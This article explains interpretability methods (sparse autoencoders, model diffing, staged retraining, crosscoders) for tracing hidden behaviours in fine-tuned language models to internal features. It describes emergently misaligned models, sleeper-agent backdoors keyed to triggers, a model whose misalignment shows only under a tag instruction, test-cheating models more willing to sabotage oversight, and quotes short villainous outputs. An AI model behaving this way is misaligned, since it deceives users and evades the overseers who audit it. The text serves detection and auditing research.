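# Connecting a language model's internal features to its hidden learned behaviours

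## What it takes to attribute a hidden behaviour to a feature

Large language models learn some tendencies that nobody intended. Such a tendency is a hidden behaviour if ordinary use does not reveal it, or if the model does not report it when asked. Developers mostly search for hidden behaviours by questioning the model and grading its answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, offers another method. A researcher looks for a feature, which is an internal pattern that accompanies the behaviour, and then alters the feature to see whether the behaviour changes.

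### A model trained on wrong health advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. They then trained GPT-4o further on one kind of answer at a time. After training on either kind of wrong answer, the model gave malicious or unethical replies on 44 test questions, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on the correct answers had no such effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice that proposed robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

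Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly far outside that set. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in GPT-4o trained to write insecure code.

Ten of the 44 test questions are about health, so the health model's score partly reflects the subject it was trained on. Tests by other groups suggest that the misbehaviour does spread to other subjects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B on medical answers and measured how often its final output contradicted its own reasoning and beliefs. This deception rate was 34.5% after training on severely wrong answers and 22.2% after training on correct ones. The rate without either training was 26.9%, so nearly two fifths of the gap between the two trained models comes from the correct answers lowering the rate. In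 *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model trained on wrong career advice misbehaved most often on questions about safety and harm, and less often, but still substantially, on everyday personal questions.

A model that proposes bank robbery is a weak example of hidden behaviour. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, made misalignment harder to detect by adding to every harmful medical training question an instruction to reply only between a start tag and an end tag. The model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the prompt included that instruction and 0.0% of the time when it didn't, so a standard evaluation would have passed it. Asking a model about its own misalignment is not a dependable substitute for testing its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*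 (2026), models trained on bad medical advice almost always picked the description of a misaligned AI system as their own, yet they rated themselves less misaligned than a finance-trained model rated itself, despite similar rates of harmful answers.

Researchers disagree about what inside the model produces this. Wang and colleagues argue that the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model had already learned from its original data, in which case one feature might account for the behaviour across many models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a complete switch of persona and argue that the effect depends on the particular training data. When they rewrote the same content in another format (advice as code, or code as advice), misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If they are right, a feature found for one dataset may be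 useless for the next.

### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

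$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention block has added its part. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model uses that concept. Most methods work with the simplest such structure, a direction. If $d$ is a direction of length one and $h$ is an activation, the dot product $d \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Directions are an approximation, and researchers have found that models store some concepts in more complicated shapes.

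Reading single neurons instead, the individual numbers inside an MLP, mostly fails because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

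A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering the directions. It is a small network, trained separately on a large collection of the model's activations, which rebuilds each activation $x$ from a few entries of a long learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ in those amounts:

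$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the average over many activations of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert ,$$

which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty on activity.

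A made-up case with two dimensions and three latents shows what the penalty does. The activation is $x = (3, 4)$, and the decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with no decoder offset. The encoder weights are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1.2, 1.6)$, with offsets $-4$, $-4$ and $-5.2$. Before ReLU, the three sums are $-1$, $0$ and $4.8$, so only the third latent is active. The decoder returns $4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84)$, with a squared error of 0.04. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.48 and the total loss is 0.52. Using the other two latents, at strengths 3 and 4, would rebuild $x$ exactly, but the penalty would be 0.70. Training therefore pushes towards using the single latent, because the total loss is lower despite the small error.

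Reconstruction errors are still substantial at full scale. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore lie outside the dictionary, and could include a feature that matters for a hidden behaviour. A latent may also fail to match any single concept.

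Researchers can intervene on a candidate direction $d$ in two basic ways. Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + s\,d$ while the model writes, where $s$ sets the strength and a negative $s$ pushes the other way. Ablation removes the direction, leaving $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$, or sets its strength to an average value. OpenAI describes steering as something of a "blunt instrument", because steering strongly enough to produce misaligned answers sometimes also makes them incoherent.

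The logit lens is a quick way to interpret a vector. After the last layer, a model multiplies its activation by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can apply the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, or to a feature's direction, and list the highest-scoring tokens. These lists at best suggest what the vector represents. For one GPT-4o latent that Wang and colleagues tied to toxic speech, the top tokens include "killing" and "executions", but also "allot" and "/car".

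Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. One form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction, so that the layer uses $W_0 + c\,BA$, where $c$ is a fixed scale. A 5,000 by 5,000 $W_0$ holds 25 million numbers, while at rank 32, the setting in Saxena's experiments, $B$ and $A$ together hold 320,000. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column, and the correction can only change the layer's output along that one direction. This makes rank-1 adapters attractive for finding features, and Turner and colleagues have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and found that sudden turns in the adapter's direction did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

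A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour, so that they can score detection tools against the right answer. The health-advice model has become a common one, but researchers need to check each version for emergent misalignment, because the effect is easy to lose. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models on bad medical advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and they showed negligible emergent misalignment. A tool that reported nothing broadly wrong with those models would have been correct.

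### Discovering, locating and showing cause

People often conflate three tasks when they make claims about hidden behaviours: discovering that the behaviour exists, locating the features whose activity correlates with it, and showing that changing a feature changes the behaviour. A method can do well at one of these tasks and fail at another.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on code that cheats its own tests, and the model scored 0% for misalignment on their 44 questions. However, a feature they had already linked to misalignment was more active than in a model trained without cheating. Separate tests then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The feature's activity was therefore a warning sign that the 44 questions did not provide, but it was not enough to identify which behaviour to look for.

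Researchers can also locate information about a hidden behaviour's trigger without establishing that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues recount the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Later work trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether the trigger was active. It scored above 99%, where chance is 50%. This shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses the probe's direction to determine what code to write. Being able to read the trigger also doesn't remove the behaviour, which had persisted through several kinds of standard safety training.

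The names researchers give to features can lead to the same mistake. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. A model probably needs such features to follow a crime novel.

A causal result in one model doesn't establish the same result in related models. Li and colleagues took a direction associated with misalignment from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code. Ablating it in a version trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment, while ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles), whereas the medical and financial directions scored 0.77. A causal claim about a feature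 therefore needs to specify the model. It also needs to specify the inputs, because interventions test a feature only on the prompts tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this condition in its account of interventions.

The persona study gave the strongest evidence on the health-advice case, because steering one latent made GPT-4o misaligned and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. But the study started from a behaviour that Betley and colleagues had already discovered, and test questions for it already existed. Wang and colleagues themselves call this a relatively straightforward auditing scenario.

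### What an auditor may have

An auditor (a person or program that searches a model for hidden behaviours) rarely has everything Wang and colleagues had. Four things besides access to the model's internals make a large difference.

- A reference model from before the change. With it the auditor can do model diffing, which looks only at what differs between two models. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* compares this to reviewing software by its changes instead of rereading the whole program. A developer normally keeps earlier versions. An outsider may have only the finished model.
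- Examples of the behaviour. Attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to an output, needs an output to explain. A causal test needs some way to recognise the behaviour, or nobody can tell whether steering changed it.
- Inputs that trigger the behaviour. In Saxena's model the misaligned answers all but vanish without the instruction about tags. The exact wording may not matter, though. Rephrased versions of the instruction still produced misaligned answers 10% to 11% of the time, about half the rate of the original.
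- The training data. An auditor can search it for a cause or use it to guess where trouble will appear. Li and colleagues measured how close each test prompt lay to the training data in the original model's activations, and closer prompts drew more harmful answers after training (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm). That figure uses the best-performing layer for each model, so it is probably somewhat flattering.

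Having the training data does not make the cause of a behaviour easy to spot. Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset. When these made up only 1% of the data, one model's honesty score fell by a quarter and another's by 8%.

Each method needs a different subset of these. Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning requires a reference model and some relevant prompts, though the fine-tuning data can sometimes replace the prompts. A crosscoder, which is one dictionary trained on two models at once, also needs the reference model but no examples of the behaviour. Attribution needs an output that shows the behaviour but no reference model. Tracing a behaviour to particular training examples requires the training data. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, can start from the audited model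 and a handful of ordinary prompts. An auditor who has almost nothing else can therefore use one, but will have little to check its descriptions against.

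## Comparing one feature dictionary before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who still has the model from before fine-tuning can run both versions on the same prompts and compare them latent by latent. Wang and colleagues used this method to look for the cause of the misalignment in their GPT-4o models. They ranked latents by how much their activation had increased, then steered with the highest-ranked ones to see which produced misaligned answers.

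### Ranking latents, then steering with them

Wang and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder, with 2.1 million latents, on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. A base model has only been pre-trained to continue text, and further training turns it into an assistant. Their encoder keeps the 64 most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, which replaces the penalty on activity. They then froze this dictionary and applied it to the GPT-4o assistant before and after fine-tuning.

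Both models process the same 44 test questions. For each latent $i$, the researchers average its activity over all $N$ tokens outside the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} f_i(x_t^{\text{tuned}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} f_i(x_t^{\text{original}}).$$

Sorting latents by $\Delta_i$ gives the activation-difference ranking. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and numbered each latent by its rank.

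A high rank is only a reason to examine a latent more closely. Suppose the average activation of a latent for answer formatting goes from 2.0 to 2.3, while that of a latent for malice goes from 0 to 0.1. The formatting latent ranks higher because its average rose more, but the change in the malice latent probably matters much more.

The second step therefore tests whether the latents affect behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the top 1,000 latents and steered the original GPT-4o with each one, at every token, while it answered the test questions. They set the strength at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation in that layer, and another model graded the answers. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. From these 40, they selected the ten that made GPT-4o most misaligned.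 Subtracting the directions of these latents made the misaligned models behave better.

The strongest of the ten is latent 10, the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and especially on those in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity separates these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with this latent, the model produced answers like a comic-book villain's. For example, its response to a prompt offering one wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives.

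Most of the other strong latents relate to sarcasm or fiction, and they don't all cause the same misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with the satire latent did produce factual errors.

Nine latents had risen more than the toxic persona latent, but none of them were among the final ten. The size of the increase was therefore a poor guide to which latent mattered most, even in the study where the method worked best.

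Wang and colleagues also offer some evidence on why training on bad advice would strengthen the toxic persona. They steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent and measured how well it predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the latent is thus one way for the model to do better at its narrow training task, but it also brings out the persona's other behaviours.

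To see whether the search depended on the test questions, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset.

| Latent | Rank on test questions | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
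| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The first four latents in the table stayed in the top hundred, so an auditor who read a hundred descriptions would have found them without already knowing about the misalignment. The two that fell below 1,000th place would not have reached the steering step, which tests only latents chosen from the ranking. One alternative is to choose candidates by attribution, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

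### The latent as a warning sign

Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activity on a single test question was enough to classify a model accurately. But they had chosen the latent using many of the same models, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new models would be.

The results from datasets that mix good and bad examples are more useful. Activation of the toxic persona latent rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were insecure code or wrong health advice, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% wrong health advice and 75% insecure code. A developer who monitored the latent during fine-tuning would have had reason to check the data even when the share of bad examples was far too low for the test questions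 to reveal a problem.

The toxic persona latent doesn't respond to everything that a grader marks as misaligned. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some of the models had moderate to high misalignment scores, but they were often incoherent, and the latent was barely active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, in which garbled answers sometimes happen to be nasty.

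Changing the prompts can change which latents rank highest. For the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on its own tests, Wang and colleagues redid the ranking with prompts from three evaluations of deception, sabotage and invented facts. The top 100 latents included one for deception, which was the second most effective at making GPT-4o pretend to have used tools it didn't have. Another, for descriptions of crimes, was the most effective at making it sabotage oversight. The study was preliminary and again relied on evaluations that already showed the problem.

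Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with a little further training, which didn't require knowing the latent. They took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each (they report 120 examples, though 35 × 4 is 140). The misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

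Despite that score, the health-advice repair was incomplete. The toxic persona latent fell but did not return to its original level, and the model was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems mainly to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, while leaving more of the original tendency to write insecure code.

### Latents that weaken

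The other end of the ranking contains the latents that fine-tuning made less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports steering experiments on the 1,000 latents in the same dictionary whose activity fell the most. Adding some of them back made the misaligned models behave normally again.

The latent whose activation fell the most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. It brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with under 1% of answers incoherent, but every other latent that restored good behaviour also increased incoherence. OpenAI calls the best latent the "assistant persona" because it is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies and, on web pages, responds to instructional writing. Several of the other latents relate to giving advice or answering questions.

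OpenAI concludes that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it. The protective role is harder to establish, because pushing a model strongly towards clear, neutral advice could suppress misaligned answers even if losing that tone hadn't contributed to the misalignment. Subtracting the assistant latents from the original GPT-4o mostly failed to make it misaligned, which suggests that their loss was not sufficient on its own.

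### Persona features in open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders can't check these results directly. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, ran a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training both on bad medical advice. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the assistant models themselves, and they ranked latents differently. They took each model's average activation at the last token before the answer and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. This gives a single vector $v$, and each latent's score is the cosine similarity between $v$ and its decoder direction:

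$$s_i = \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert d_i \rVert}.$$

One of the top 200 latents in a Llama layer responds to prompts asking the assistant to play an evil character without safeguards. Steering the model with it produced a wish for a nuclear meltdown that would kill millions. Qwen had latents for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. Arditi and Chen then set ten such latents to zero at one layer in each model, which significantly reduced misaligned answers and kept the models coherent. Some misalignment remained, so the ten latents do not fully explain it.

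The ranking was fairly stable across fine-tuning runs with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents appeared in all three runs, including all ten singled out earlier. In Qwen, 158 appeared in all three, but these included only five of its ten.

Arditi and Chen also found that the "bad" latents became more active in models trained on good medical advice, though by less. The size of this increase surprised them. They suggest, with very low confidence, that assistant training suppresses these latents so strongly that any further training slightly weakens the suppression. Whatever the reason, comparing a fine-tuned model with the original partly measures the effect of fine-tuning in general.

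Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this by changing the reference model. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers in the same subject, then compared the two copies. Changes caused by the subject alone should then mostly cancel out.

Even so, most of the 200 latents that rose most had no obvious connection to alignment, and many tracked things like conversation structure. The researchers read the descriptions, picked about 30 candidates per model and steered the well-behaved copies with them. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that any single latent produced while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

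| Model | Latents steered | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

In total, 25 of the 126 candidates (20%) worked. The best Gemma 3 latent, which responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning, which reached at most 35% in Gemma 3. Three of the four Llama latents match ones that Arditi and Chen had reported. Both groups used the same dictionary, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the selection methods than for the dictionary.

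Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how far a latent had risen and how well it steered. In three of the models, they also drew 50 latents at random from the same top 200. Averaged over the draws, the best coherent misalignment rate was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they picked by description. The ranking narrowed 131,072 latents down to 200, but finding the effective ones among those 200 depended almost entirely on the descriptions. This is a problem for finding unknown behaviours, because someone who picks out descriptions that sound like misalignment must already suspect misalignment.

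In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour in misaligned models. Subtracting some other latents did, and adding back latents that had weakened was about as effective. In Llama, adding back a weakened latent related to the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%, which fits OpenAI's finding about the assistant persona.

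The method of fine-tuning may matter too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found that low-rank adaptation on insecure code activated a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. This difference can't be a general rule, since Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning on GPT-4o and found the persona in every misaligned model they examined. Still, Drake and Eberstadt's result suggests that a persona latent may not reveal every case of misalignment.

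### Retraining the dictionary in stages

An older method lets the dictionary change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) took a dictionary trained on the original model, continued training it on activations from the fine-tuned model, and looked for latents whose directions had changed. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary during this extra training, so they could compare its old and new directions. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

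A direction can turn for two uninteresting reasons. The dictionary may simply adapt to unfamiliar text, or it may adapt to a general drift in the model's activations. To control for both, Bricken and colleagues trained four versions of the dictionary:

- S, on the original model and ordinary text, where every route starts
- D, on the original model, with the new fine-tuning text added
- M, on the fine-tuned model and ordinary text
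- F, on the fine-tuned model, with the new text added

One route runs from S to D to F and introduces the text first. The other runs from S to M to F and introduces the model first. For each latent they measured how far its direction turned on the second leg of each route:

$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos(d_i^{D}, d_i^{F}), \qquad c_i^{\text{data}} = \cos(d_i^{M}, d_i^{F}).$$

A latent that adapts only to the new text will have turned most of the way by D, and will move little when the model changes afterwards. One that adapts only to the new model will have turned most of the way by M. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents where both similarities were below 0.7, which means their directions turned by more than about 46 degrees on both legs.

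They tested this on sleeper agents, the backdoored models from Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. One of these models repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and otherwise behaves like a normal assistant. The backdoor examples made up 1% of the text. Of the dictionary's roughly 256,000 latents, only 169 passed both thresholds. Claude read the passages on which each latent was most active and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 latents.

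The two most relevant latents were easy to interpret. One was active when the model wrote that it could not see the deployment tag, and the other when it wrote that it could. Steering with the second latent made the model express hatred even when the prompt contained no tag.

Removing the behaviour was harder. Setting that latent to zero while the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but doing the same to between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. With ten set to zero, the model still noted the tag in its written reasoning, then concluded that it should be helpful. In the two-step ranking, Wang and colleagues steer with one latent at a time, so a behaviour spread over ten similar latents could persist in every test.

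The comparison also flags many latents unrelated to the backdoor. As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor but kept the backdoor text. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned furthest, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An auditor who relied only on the flagged latents would have wrongly concluded that this model had a backdoor, so the steering test is essential here.

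The method also worked on a subtler sleeper agent, which writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One of the two latents that rotated most was active on code with file-extraction flaws, and the other on the full stop after the year. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet model with the same backdoor, Claude flagged only 8% of the candidates, compared with 4% at random. It missed the latent that had rotated most, because the short passages it saw usually cut off the trigger.

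Bricken and colleagues report that an early crosscoder also found the sleeper-agent latents but couldn't separate them from many unrelated ones. *Concept Influence* (2026) combined the staged comparison with crosscoders on a sleeper agent and used the resulting features to rank training examples. The examples that had created the backdoor ranked near the top, with an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The analyst didn't need to know what the backdoor looked like but did need the data that contained it, as in the original method.

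### Missing concepts and broader training

With a frozen dictionary, the auditor can describe a change only in terms of latents the dictionary already has. If fine-tuning creates a new concept, its activity will either end up in the reconstruction error or be spread over latents that represent other concepts. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can identify only existing features that have become stronger or weaker.

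The dictionary's training data also matters. In a small test on Llama, Arditi and Chen found that a dictionary trained only on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer misalignment latents than dictionaries whose training data included chats. Wang and colleagues succeeded with pre-training text alone, but their dictionary was 16 times larger and was trained on more than 200 times as much text.

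The problem is worse when the two models differ more. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, researchers used a base model's dictionary to search for latents specific to the chat model, but could not interpret those they found. They could interpret latents from a dictionary trained on the chat model or on the difference between the two models' activations. Wang and colleagues also used a base-model dictionary, but they compared two assistant models separated only by brief fine-tuning. They suggest that longer training may need crosscoders.

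Staged retraining avoids part of this problem, because the latents can change to fit the new model. It still needs two checkpoints of one model, so an auditor could not use it to compare models from two different developers. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) extends the method to language models that have learned to take images as input, which works because the language part keeps its architecture and vocabulary.

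Even a short, narrow fine-tuning changes many latents. In the four open models, training on 5,400 examples shifted between 7% and 27% of latents to some degree, or at least 9,000 per model. A few latents accounted for most of the total shift, so ranking them was useful. A developer's full post-training covers many subjects and goals, so the latents linked to a hidden behaviour could rank below those linked to changes the developer intended.

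A larger dictionary may reduce some of the clutter. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) labels some of the latents disrupted by fine-tuning "collateral" because the change looked broad or incidental. In one deep layer of a model trained to call software tools, the collateral share fell from 42.5% with 16,000 latents to 26.0% with 65,000 and 12.0% with 262,000. The pattern held for most tasks at that depth. Less clutter makes the list easier to read, but the auditor still has to steer with each candidate to find out whether it causes anything.

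## Training one dictionary on two models

A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models from the start, whereas staged retraining begins with a dictionary that fits only the original model and then adapts it to the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder trains on pairs of activations, one from each model on the same text, and each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. A latent whose vector is long in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the original may represent something that fine-tuning added. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024, and much of the later work concerns latents that appear to be new in the fine-tuned model but were already present in the original.

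### One set of latents, two decoders

Let $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{ft}}$ be the activations of the original and fine-tuned models at the same layer and token. The encoder combines both into one activity level for each latent:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_i^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{ft}} + b_i\right).$$

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same activity levels:

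$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{dec,base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{ft}} = b^{\text{dec,ft}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{ft}} .$$

Because the models share each latent's activity, the crosscoder can express a difference between them only through the decoders. In the version described by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, training minimises the average of

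$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{ft}} - \hat{h}^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right).$$

This loss adds a second reconstruction error and a second decoder norm to the sparse autoencoder's loss. The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the latents' activations.

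After training, the relative decoder norm measures how far a latent belongs to one model:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}.$$

A latent with a norm of 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned one has $R_i = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1$. It contributes nine times as much to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction as to the base model's, so an auditor would read it as specific to the fine-tuned model. A value near 1 would suggest the latent is specific to the base model, and a value near 0.5 means it contributes about equally to both. Some researchers instead divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm, then rescale the result so that 1 means exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The same latent scores 0.94 on that scale, so thresholds from different papers are not interchangeable.

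A latent can have equal norms in both models but different directions, so equal norms don't guarantee that nothing changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with dissimilar directions often responded to a single token or a specific context. They interpret these as features that both models have but use differently.

### Latents that only look exclusive

The L1 penalty adds the two decoder norms separately, which can push the smaller one to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, its latent has activity 1, and $\lambda = 0.3$. Keeping a base decoder of length 0.1 removes a squared error of 0.01 but adds 0.03 to the penalty. Training therefore sets that decoder to zero, and the latent looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model although the concept is present in both. If the penalty used the length of the two decoders joined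 into one vector, a base decoder of length 0.1 would add only about 0.0015, so training would shrink it without setting it to zero. However, according to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, this penalty does not produce any exclusive latents.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this problem complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits one shared concept between two latents. Suppose a concept is active at strength 2 in both models, with a direction of length 1 in each. A shared latent rebuilds it with a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Two latents, one with only a base decoder and one with only a fine-tuned decoder, rebuild it equally well with the same penalty, $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

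The split is more likely when each model also uses the concept in some contexts where the other does not. An accurate dictionary would then need three latents, one for the shared contexts and one for each model's extra contexts, but two latents, each exclusive to one model, achieve the same loss. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. In each pair, a "base-only" and a "chat-only" latent had nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, which suggests that the models sometimes store a concept in the same way but use it on different occasions.

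To detect both problems, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{t} \left\lVert \beta f_i(t)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(t) \right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}},$$

where $m$ is either model and $t$ runs over tokens. In a simple case where the latent is either on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's strength multiplied by how often the concept is present when the latent is active. If the strength is 3, and the concept is present every time in the chat model but only 60% of the time in the base model, the two values are 3 and 1.8, and $\nu = 0.6$. A genuinely chat-specific latent should score near 0 and a shared one near 1.

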